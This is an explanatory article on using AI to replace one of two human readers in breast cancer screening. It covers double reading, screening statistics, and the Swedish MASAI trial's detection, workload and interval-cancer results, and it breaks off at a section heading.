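# AI replacing one of two human readers in breast cancer screening programmes

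## Why two radiologists read each mammogram, and how AI can take one reader's place

Breast cancer screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, to find and treat cancers early. Norway and Germany invite women aged 50 to 69, and Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74. In most European programmes, two radiologists (doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images) read every mammogram, which is called double reading. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Double reading finds more cancers, but it takes twice as many readings, and breast radiologists are scarce. Since 2021, researchers in Sweden, Denmark and Germany have tested or simulated using AI software to replace one of the two readings, and parts of Sweden and Denmark now do this in routine screening.

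### One mammogram's way through a programme

When a 58-year-old woman in Germany attends screening, a radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. Two radiologists then read the images independently. If neither sees anything suspicious, no further steps follow until her next invitation. If either suspects something, the two readers and a head radiologist look at the images again at a consensus meeting. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls her, meaning it calls her back for further tests such as ultrasound, extra X-ray views or magnetic resonance imaging (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some recalled women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for examination under a microscope.

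In the Norwegian programme in 2024, only 7.2% of examinations went to consensus discussion, 3.2% led to recall and 0.63% ended in a diagnosis of cancer.

Double reading varies from country to country, and some of the differences matter once AI is involved. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second radiologist sees the first one's verdict, and difficult cases can go to consensus. In the southern Netherlands the second radiologist reads blind, and a suspicion from either reader is enough for recall, without a meeting. English programmes send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. According to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, second readers there who know the first verdict seem to copy some of the recall decisions, so those cases never reach arbitration. The tendency to follow a machine against one's own evidence, whether or not it flags something,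 is called automation bias.

### What the second reading buys, and what it costs

Double reading is usually said to find 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the first report from the Swedish MASAI trial, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, takes this figure from a 2008 meta-analysis. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) give a similar estimate of 37 more cancers found per 100,000 mammograms. They also report 48 fewer interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some of the evidence is old, as the three studies behind the guidelines' accuracy estimates all used film, which digital images have since replaced.

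*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), a Dutch study of 99,013 digital mammography examinations, found a larger gain than older estimates. The first reader alone would have recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second reader added 612 recalls and 82 cancers, raising detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations. The extra recalls found one cancer for every seven or eight women, a lower rate than the first reader's, and the extra invasive cancers were more often low grade. The study had no consensus meeting, which can overrule one reader's correct suspicion, and this may explain part of the difference from the older estimates.

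In Norway, 23% of the cancers that screening found had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022). One reader picked at random from each pair would have missed about half of those, or roughly one screen-detected cancer in nine. The Dutch second reader's share, 82 of 698, is nearly identical. Both calculations assume that radiologists read the same way whether or not a colleague reads after them, and Coolen and colleagues say they cannot be sure of this. The same assumption applies to every design that leaves one human reading alone.

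Whether double reading also leads to more false alarms depends largely on how a programme settles disagreements. It did in the Netherlands, where every disagreement meant a recall. But *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) found that double reading with arbitration raised detection and lowered recall. The European Commission's pooled estimate is 443 more false alarms per 100,000 mammograms with double reading, though the margin of error includes zero.

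Double reading mainly takes up radiologists' time, though replacing one reader with AI would save less of it than one might think. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) measured a median of 25 seconds per reading in Norway. Allowing a full minute to be safe, they estimated that screen reading took 6.5 person-years nationwide in 2024, or 9% of breast radiologists' work. Replacing one reader would reduce that to 4.5%. Recall assessments take about an hour each, and if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional work would exceed all the time saved on reading. Still, Norway and much of Europe are short of breast radiologists, and the shortage may well get worse because guidelines now recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies too.

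### The measures, worked through on 1,000 women

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women who all attend screening, two radiologists read each mammogram and the programme recalls 30 women. Six of the 30 have cancer and 24 do not. Of the 970 women who are not recalled, two are diagnosed with breast cancer before their next invitation. The group therefore has eight women with known cancer and 992 without.

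| Measure | Meaning | In this group |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women called back for further tests | 30 of 1,000, or 3% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found by screening per 1,000 women screened | 6 per 1,000 |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due | 2 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | Share of all cancers (screen-detected plus interval) that screening found | 6 of 8, or 75% |
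| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 968 of 992, or 97.6% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | Share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer | 6 of 30, or 20% |
| Screen-reading workload | Number of human readings | 2,000, plus any at consensus |

Workload is measured in readings, not hours. Larsen and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because the mammograms left for humans may take longer to read, and consensus meetings also take time. Measured sensitivity falls the longer researchers wait for interval cancers to appear, and the three studies behind the European guidelines' estimates of sensitivity waited one, two and three years.

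A higher detection rate is useful only if women benefit from having the additional cancers found. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of cancer cells confined to the milk ducts, and some cases would never become dangerous. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm in the woman's lifetime is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. In *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) report that estimates of overdiagnosis range from 1% to 54% of screen-detected cancers. They add that AI calls for particular care because it might be especially good at spotting the tiny calcium deposits that often accompany low-grade DCIS.

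Suppose that AI finds two more cancers in the invented group, raising detection from 6 to 8 per 1,000. If these would otherwise have surfaced as interval cancers, sensitivity rises to 100% and two women get earlier treatment. If they are instead two harmless cases of DCIS, the two interval cancers still appear and no woman is better off, even though sensitivity rises to 8 of 10. The interval cancer rate falls to zero in the first scenario but stays at 2 per 1,000 in the second. That is why the MASAI researchers made the interval cancer rate their main outcome, although it meant a two-year wait.

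Trials that remove a reader usually test whether the new method is *no worse* than the old one, not whether it is better. No trial can show that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers decide in advance on a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they will accept while still calling the new method no worse. Suppose double reading leaves 20 interval cancers per 10,000 women and the margin is 20%, which makes the limit 24. The trial then finds 21 under the new method. Because that figure is partly luck, statisticians calculate a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. In a very large trial the interval might run from 18 to 23, and the new method would pass because the whole range is below 24. In a small trial the same 21 might come with an interval of 12 to 32. That result would be inconclusive, because a true rate of 30 would also fit the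 data.

A method can therefore pass a non-inferiority test even if it is slightly worse. How much worse is acceptable is a value judgement. The MASAI researchers set their limit at 20% more interval cancers, taking the saving in workload into account.

### Where AI can enter

An AI system for mammography scores how suspicious each examination looks, and many systems also mark the places on the image that raised the score. Transpara, the commercial product used in both MASAI and the Norwegian simulations by Larsen and colleagues, sorts examinations into ten groups of roughly equal size, with group 10 the most suspicious. Programmes can use these scores in quite different ways. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, think that AI could "at least partly replace one of the readers" but say the best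 way to use it is unknown.

In AI triage, software scores every mammogram before any radiologist reads it, and the score determines how many radiologists will. MASAI gave examinations with scores 1 to 9 to one radiologist and those with score 10 to two. The radiologists saw the score as they read because Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing the risk would make them slower to recall low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. A programme could instead hide the score from the readers and use it only to sort the worklist.

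In reader replacement, one radiologist reads every mammogram and the AI's verdict counts as the other reading. Somebody has to set the score above which the AI's reading counts as suspicious. If the two readings are to stay independent, the AI's verdict must stay hidden from the radiologist until the consensus meeting, where humans can overrule it. Replacing a reader may send more examinations to that meeting. In a simulation by Larsen and colleagues, the share going to consensus rose from 8.8% to 10.4% when the AI flagged as many examinations as an average radiologist does. It also matters which reader the AI replaces. In the study population of *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, another simulation, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate, so the researchers expected to miss more cancers by replacing them than by replacing the first readers.

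The software can also assist a radiologist during reading. The oldest method is to mark suspicious areas on the image, which the reader sees either from the start or after a first unaided look, as in MASAI, which combined triage with marks on examinations scored 8 to 10. A later method, used more sparingly, is an alert shown after the reader has judged an examination normal. In PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, this "safety net" appeared only if the radiologist called an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious. It showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look, and the radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion. The other radiologist on the case did not see the alert unless also using the AI viewer. The same software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the worklist, so the reader saw the AI's assessment before reading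 them.

AI can also be a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the AI's output is shown afterwards for women they have not recalled. Schiaffino and colleagues report that a Hungarian programme found 5 to 13% more cancers this way, with a modest rise in recalls. This saves no readings and adds a few.

The last design is the most radical because the AI clears the lowest-scoring mammograms without any human looking at them. Nobody sees the AI's output for these women, except perhaps in a later audit. In the Norwegian simulation, using two readers for scores 6 to 10 and none for the rest would have halved the number of readings and missed 17 of 752 screen-detected cancers. Clearing everything up to score 9 would have cut readings by 90% and missed 99 of the cancers. Hovda and colleagues doubt that current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act leave room for this design.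 As they understand it, the Act requires humans to oversee such decisions in health care.

### The position before 2021

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, in 1998, and by 2008 American radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The early programs looked for features that engineers had specified by hand, while newer systems learn what to look for from large collections of images. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) regard this as a difference in kind.

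The older software marked far too much. Taylor and Potts pooled ten studies of single readers with and without it and found that recalls rose with the software but cancer detection did not rise significantly. The British trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) enrolled 31,057 women to test the software as a substitute for the second reader. The review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that single reading with the software detected 7.02 cancers per 1,000, against 7.06 with double reading, but raised recall from 3.4% to 3.9%, or five more women in every 1,000.

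Several studies that ran the newer AI on stored mammograms with known outcomes reported that it matched or beat radiologists, but Freeman and colleagues, who reviewed this work for the UK National Screening Committee, were not persuaded. The favourable comparisons came from five small laboratory studies with 1,086 women in total, nearly half of whom had cancer. In three larger studies, covering 79,910 women, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists in consensus. When used to filter out low-risk mammograms, AI removed those of about half of the women, along with 0 to 10% of the cancers that radiologists had found. The reviewers found no prospective studies, which would have used AI on women as they came in for screening.

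Studies that use stored images also have a flaw that more data can't fix. The original radiologists decided which women had further tests, so if they cleared a woman whom the AI now flags, nobody knows what those tests would have found. A small cancer that took years to surface would be counted as a false alarm by the AI. An interval cancer would be counted as a detection by the AI, though a consensus meeting might have looked at the flagged spot and dismissed it. A simulation by Larsen and colleagues, published in 2022 but based on mammograms from 2009 to 2018, gives an idea of the size of the problem. With AI as one of two readers, the detection rate was 5.9 per 1,000 if the consensus meetings caught none of the later interval cancers sent to them, and 6.5 if they caught them all. The real programme, with two radiologists, had found 6.1.

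## The MASAI trial in Sweden: detection and workload when most mammograms had one reader

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, led the trial, which ran from April 2021 to December 2022 at four sites in south-west Sweden (Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg). For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, AI software scored each mammogram, and the great majority were then read by only one radiologist.

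The trial had no exclusion criteria. Invitation letters and text-message reminders described it, and women could opt out at their visit. Only 172 of 106,106 did, so the participants were nearly the same group who would have come for screening without the trial. Most were aged 40 to 74 and were screened every 18 months, or every two years from the age of 55. About 2% were screened every year because they had previously had breast cancer or had a moderate hereditary risk of it.

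### How the trial handled a mammogram

After the radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the examination to one of the two groups, with equal chances. The radiologists knew which group it was in, but the woman and the radiographer did not, so the assignment could not affect who attended or how good the images were.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram and the software never analysed it. The second reader could see the first reader's verdict, as is normal in the Skåne region. MASAI therefore compared AI with this form of double reading, not the independent form that Norway and Germany use. If second readers tend to agree with a verdict they can see, the Skåne standard may be a little easier to match than independent double reading.

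In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, analysed the images first. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. They had marked more than 10,000 cancers in that collection, including some on earlier mammograms where the cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with the second again seeing the first one's assessment.

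According to the trial's public registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the plan was for about 10% of examinations to have two readers. In Skåne, only 7.2% received a score of 10, the score that led to double reading. Another 0.7% received no score from the software and had ordinary double reading.

The radiologists saw the score in their worklist and on the screen with the images before they began reading. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots and rated each from 1 to 98. These marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were instructed to read the mammogram without them before switching them on. The researchers left marks off mammograms scored 1 to 7 to avoid cluttering the reading or causing false alarms. In one published example, the software circled a small mass with spiky edges on a mammogram that scored 10.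 The woman had an invasive cancer 5 mm across that had not reached the lymph nodes.

The worklist flagged the most suspicious 1% of mammograms, those with a score above 9.8, as "10H". Readers were to recall the women with these mammograms unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The software could not recall anyone by itself. In both groups, a radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. Radiologists could also recall a woman because of a symptom she had reported, such as a lump, if the mammogram could not safely be called normal.

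Sixteen radiologists did all the reading. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to read for, with 1 to 3 assigning them to the control group and 4 to 6 to the AI group. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging were allowed to read alone, which excluded one of the sixteen.

### The safety check after 80,000 women

Removing a reader might have caused radiologists to miss cancers, so the researchers planned an analysis after 80,000 women had joined. The programme had been finding about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers set 3 per 1,000 as the lowest acceptable rate in the AI group, and could have stopped the trial if detection fell to that level. They also monitored the overall recall rate throughout the trial, since a drop below its earlier level of 2.1% could have been a sign of missed cancers.

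Lång and colleagues reported the result in 2023. Of the 80,033 women randomised, 39,996 in the AI group and 40,024 in the control group entered the analysis. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the researchers described the two detection rates as similar. The AI group's rate was well above the minimum set for the trial, and the trial continued.

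The limit was lenient. If the AI group had found a third fewer cancers than the control group, its rate would have been 3.4 per 1,000, which would still have passed. The result is reassuring because the AI group had a higher detection rate than the control group.

### Results for the whole trial

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported detection and workload for 105,915 of the 105,934 randomised women.

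| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancer detection rate per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Invasive cancers | 270 | 217 |
| In situ cancers | 68 | 45 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 (3.8%) | 1,958 (3.7%) |
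| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI support, in which most mammograms had one reader, detected cancer at 1.29 times the rate of screening with two readers and no AI (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). This amounted to about one extra cancer detected for every 700 women screened.

The AI group had 83 more recalls than the control group, and 76 more of its recalled women had cancer, which leaves seven additional false positives among more than 50,000 women. From the age of 60 upwards, however, false positives were more common in the AI group than in the control group.

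Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. In situ cancers, nearly all of them DCIS, rose by 51% and invasive cancers by 24%. The steeper rise in in situ cancers matters for overdiagnosis, although none of the additional DCIS was of the lowest grade. The additional invasive cancers were small. Radiologists found 226 invasive tumours of up to 20 mm with AI and 168 without, and similar numbers of larger ones (44 and 48). Invasive lobular cancers, which can look subtle on a mammogram, were less common in the AI group (31) than in the control group (40). The difference could be chance, but a smaller Spanish study of AI-supported reading also found fewer of them.

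The AI group's lead in cancers detected grew during the trial, from 20% at the safety analysis to 29% at the end. Subtracting the earlier figures from the final ones gives about 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 13,000 or so women in each. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to reading with AI and perhaps came to trust it, as follow-up of recalled women repeatedly confirmed its findings. Lång was the only reader who knew the interim results, so knowledge of them can't explain the change. The numbers are small, though, so it could be due to chance.

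### Counting the readings

The AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings, a fall of 44.2%. Per woman, that is 1.15 readings instead of 2.07. Neither figure is a round number because the researchers counted the work at consensus meetings as well, and the totals can be rebuilt almost exactly from the other results:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second readings | 3,800 for score 10, plus 368 with no score | 52,872 |
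| Consensus meetings, two radiologists each | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Sum | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Total the researchers reported | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Dropping the second reading of score-10 mammograms would have saved only 3,800 more readings, about 3% of the control group's total. Almost four fifths of the readings that remained in the AI group were first readings of mammograms scored 9 or lower, so a programme would have to reduce these to save much more.

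The number of hours saved by the 44% reduction in readings is much less certain, because the researchers did not time the readings. Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, so the 36,886 readings saved by the time of the safety analysis came to roughly 740 hours, or 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) used 29 an hour, the figure for Linköping University Hospital, and at that speed the same readings would take about 1,270 hours. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds per reading, they would take about 260 hours, a fifth of that.

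Nearly all the readings that MASAI eliminated were second readings of mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and Hovda and colleagues point out that low-risk mammograms probably take less time to read than high-risk ones. Consistent with this, radiologists in the German study by Eisemann and colleagues spent 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left untagged. The remaining readings in MASAI may have become slower, because radiologists had to look at mammograms scored 8, 9 or 10 once without the AI's marks and once with them.

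Extra recalls also offset some of the time saved. At the Norwegian estimate of one hour per recall assessment, the 83 additional recalls would take 83 hours. The 48,444 fewer readings over the whole trial would save about 970 hours at Lång's pace or 340 at the Norwegian median, so there is a net saving in either case.

Linköping has used the same software since 2021 but sends mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of the total, to two readers. Lyth and colleagues modelled the cost of screening 1,000 women there every second year from age 40 to 74. With AI, radiologists would do 11,810 fewer readings, worth €20,703, but the software licence would cost €20,840, so the hospital would save nothing on reading. Screening with AI was still €59,320 cheaper overall in the model because treating cancer at an earlier stage costs less. The saving on treatment depends on the assumption that every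 additional cancer found with AI would otherwise have appeared between screening rounds.

### Where the cancers were

In the safety analysis, the researchers broke down the AI group's results by score. They had not planned this breakdown, and it is purely descriptive.

| Score | Mammograms | Human readers | Recalls | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 259 | 6 | 0.2 |
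| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | One | 181 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 416 | 208 | 72.3 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Mammograms that the software scored 10 before any radiologist read them made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers. The 490 in the extra-high category alone contained 136 cancers, more than half of all those the radiologists found in the AI group.

Radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 (the top row) for each cancer they found, against 212 for scores of 8 and 9. At 50 an hour, the low-scoring mammograms took about 100 hours of reading per cancer. They made up two thirds of all the readings in the AI group and yielded 2.5% of its cancers. They also led to 253 of the group's 617 false alarms, although some of those women were recalled for symptoms they had reported, not for anything on the image. On these figures, a programme that let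 the software clear scores of 1 to 7 alone would save far more reading than MASAI did and lose about one detected cancer per 5,000 women with those scores.

That conclusion calls for caution because the six cancers may understate what an attentive reader could find in these mammograms. They include only cancers found by a single radiologist who had seen the low score and had no marks to look at, so any that this radiologist overlooked are missing from the table. A low score also does not rule out cancer. In earlier studies of stored mammograms with the same version of the software, only 45% of interval cancers scored 10, and the rest scored 9 or lower. Human readers had missed those cancers too, so they are not evidence that a radiologist would have caught them. The human reading is also the only routine check on the software at low scores. If an update or a new X-ray machine made the software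 give low scores to obvious cancers, a programme in which nobody read those mammograms would discover the problem only when the women fell ill.

The lone readers found 36 cancers among mammograms that the software scored 1 to 9. If they missed one cancer in nine, as the Norwegian figures suggest, a second reader would have found four or five more. This rough estimate may be too low, because cancers that the software scores low are probably harder for people to see too. Even two or three times as many missed cancers would be fewer than the AI group's lead of 41 at that point.

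MASAI could not directly compare one reader with AI and two readers without it on mammograms with the same score, because the software had not scored the control group's mammograms. Allegretto writes in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, a news report from early 2026, that Lång's team is now running the same software on those mammograms, which will make the comparison possible.

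### Using the readers' bias on purpose

The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the AI's score from the start because they wanted it to influence the readings, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Hiding the score until radiologists had reached a decision would have been one way to limit automation bias.

Their reasoning draws on how people search for rare things. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the routine work of an American hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists there, who normally saw about three cancers per 1,000 mammograms, missed 30% of the added ones. Later, six of them read all 100 in a single session, where half the mammograms showed cancer, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. The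 two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since in the second the radiologists knew that no patient depended on them. But the pattern matches laboratory experiments, in which people need stronger evidence to report a target when it rarely appears.

AI triage in MASAI sorted mammograms into two lists with very different cancer rates. One mammogram in 14 on the double-reading list led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 1,000 on the single-reading list and about one in 200 in ordinary Skåne screening. Lång and colleagues expected readers who knew the score to be more alert on the double-reading list and slower to recall women on the single-reading list. By the same logic, those readers should also miss a larger share of the cancers on the single-reading list. The design allows that risk because the list contains so few cancers.

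The results are compatible with this theory but don't establish it. Detection rose, but false positives stayed level, although the researchers had hoped they might fall among low-risk women. MASAI also used fewer readers and showed them scores and marks on the images, and its results can't separate the effects of these changes. Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4 to 5% more cancers with AI. They think that showing radiologists the scores and marks may partly explain MASAI's larger gain, and they mention the different software as another possible explanation.

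The radiologists did not always follow the software. They recalled 38.9% of the 655 women in the full trial whose mammograms it rated extra high risk, even though recall was supposed to be the default for this group. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls, an increase of more than a third.

Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that access to the AI scores had not caused harmful automation bias. But that rate would reveal only radiologists who recall too many women because the software flagged their mammograms. If a radiologist reads less carefully after seeing a low score such as 2 and misses a tumour, the error shows up later as an interval cancer. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found no excess of interval cancers in the AI group (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard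 double reading*).

Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI is safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much, and harmful automation bias could increase over time. The trial was not set up to detect this. It lasted 20 months, and because of randomisation, its radiologists read without AI in about half their sessions, which kept them in practice. Radiologists in a programme that uses AI for everyone would not get this practice. Hernström and colleagues offer radiologists' growing trust in the AI as a reason for the improving results, but that trust would also be a liability when the software is wrong.

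### How far the results carry

Women in MASAI had their mammograms at four sites, but a single unit in Malmö read all the images and examined the recalled women. All the X-ray machines were the same GE Healthcare model, and the trial used one version of one AI product. The researchers have kept the mammograms so that they can run newer versions on them and compare the results. In their 2026 review, Ciurescu and colleagues combined MASAI's detection result with those of two non-randomised prospective studies, from Stockholm and South Korea. The combined detection ratio was 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but they advised against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

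Fourteen of the trial's sixteen radiologists had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and most read over 5,000 a year. Less experienced readers produce more false positives, and Lång and colleagues expect that the two-year minimum experience for reading alone would need to be revised elsewhere. The radiologists also recalled only about 2% of women in both groups, compared with 3.2% in Norway. A programme whose readers recall women more readily might have more false positives when the software points out more suspicious spots.

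The readers knew which group they were reading for, and this may have changed how they read, for example by making them take more care when nobody would read after them. Two of the sixteen readers, Lång and Ingvar Andersson, were also researchers on the trial. It is hard to say which way this biased the results. Being watched may have made the lone readers better than they would be in routine screening, and that advantage would fade after the trial.

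The trial's figures come from one round of screening. A more sensitive method finds more cancers when a programme first uses it, partly because it detects tumours that would otherwise have been found in the next round. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of their gain, and that this part would shrink in later rounds. They plan to check by following the same women through their next screening.

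## The MASAI trial in Sweden: cancers that appeared in the two years after screening

The 29% rise in detection did not show whether removing a reader was safe, because cancers that a single radiologist misses are found only later. The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. The researchers counted every primary breast cancer that screening had not found and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The last women joined in December 2022, so the count could not be complete before December 2024.

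### What interval cancers reveal about a screening method

Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. In the Swedish register data that Lyth and colleagues used for their cost model, 23% of interval cancers in women aged 55 to 74 were at one of the two most advanced stages, against 6% of screen-detected cancers. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer*, a review of 1,810 cancers, reports that about 40% of interval cancers were grade 3, the fastest-growing kind, compared with about 21% of screen-detected ones. Grade measures how abnormal the tumour cells look. Part of the difference arises because fast-growing tumours are more likely to surface between screening rounds, so finding them earlier may help less than the gap suggests. Even so, Lång told Live Science, for *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate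 is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

The interval cancer rate is also a useful check when a programme changes its technology. Farber, Houssami and Bell (2025), in *The impact of the Breast Screen NSW transition from film to digital*, found that interval cancers rose by 0.27 per 1,000 screens after New South Wales replaced film with digital mammography. They do not know why, but screening may have found fewer progressive cancers after the change.

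Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In the review of 1,810 cancers, radiologists who knew the diagnosis looked again at the mammograms taken before 788 interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed 28%, that 32% had shown only minimal signs, and that 39% had not been visible. The cancers that had not been visible were the most aggressive, with 47% at grade 3, compared with 36% of the missed ones. If the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group had the same mix, about 26 would have been missed by the readers and 36 would not have been visible.

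AI does not remove this limit. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers that followed screening with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Radiologists who reviewed the earlier images saw nothing on 41% of them, and AI software marked the right spot on 35%. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an upgrade of MASAI's software raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

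### 82 interval cancers against 93

Gommers and colleagues reported the result in January 2026. Doctors diagnosed interval cancers in 82 of the 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 of the 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's limit was 1.20, which corresponds to about 112 interval cancers in the AI group. The whole confidence interval is below that limit, so AI-supported screening with mostly one reader was no worse than double reading by the trial's criterion.

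The trial passed narrowly. By a standard approximation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.21. That would have made the trial inconclusive, even though the AI group would still have had fewer interval cancers than the control group. Interval cancers are rare, so even a trial of 106,000 women yields few of them and the estimate is imprecise.

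The result also doesn't rule out a small harm. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. In a programme screening a million women per round, that range runs from 700 fewer interval cancers to 280 more. The increase at the upper end is about the same size as the rise in New South Wales.

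### Why the trial does not establish a 12% reduction

Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, had the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases" and gave 12% fewer interval cancers as its first finding. *MASAI RCT*, from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes the software, had the 12% reduction in its title. The figure correctly describes what happened to the women in the trial, but it is weak evidence that the AI caused the difference. The p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two methods led to the same rate of interval cancers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten.

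Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* that Gommers and colleagues acknowledged the study "was not powered to show superiority". A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The control group had 93 interval cancers, so the AI group would have needed about 68 or fewer, a fall of more than a quarter, for the difference to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction, a trial would need roughly 580,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

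Much of the reaction missed this distinction. Hall (2026), *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, reports "significant decreases" in interval cancer rates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, described the 12% reduction as a clinically relevant improvement. An expert panel was more careful and called the reduction nonsignificant (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). By contrast, adding magnetic resonance imaging to mammography for women with extremely dense breasts clearly reduced interval cancers, from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000, according to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That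 method also produced about 80 false positives per 1,000 screens.

The AI group in MASAI also had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable features. It had 75 invasive interval cancers, against 89 in the control group, and 38 interval cancers larger than 20 mm, against 48. Lund University put the difference in large cancers at 19%, but the counts give 21%. The AI group also had 43 invasive interval cancers of subtypes other than luminal A, against 59. Luminal A tumours are sensitive to hormones, usually grow slowly and have the best outlook. The other subtypes include triple-negative cancers, which lack the three receptors that many drugs target. The AI group had 12 of these, against 16.

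These counts are encouraging because they all differ in the same direction. But they overlap, since one tumour can be invasive, large and triple-negative at once, so they are not three separate confirmations. Gommers and colleagues reported them only descriptively. Even the widest gap, 43 against 59, has an approximate confidence interval from 51% fewer cancers to 8% more.

### Sensitivity and specificity

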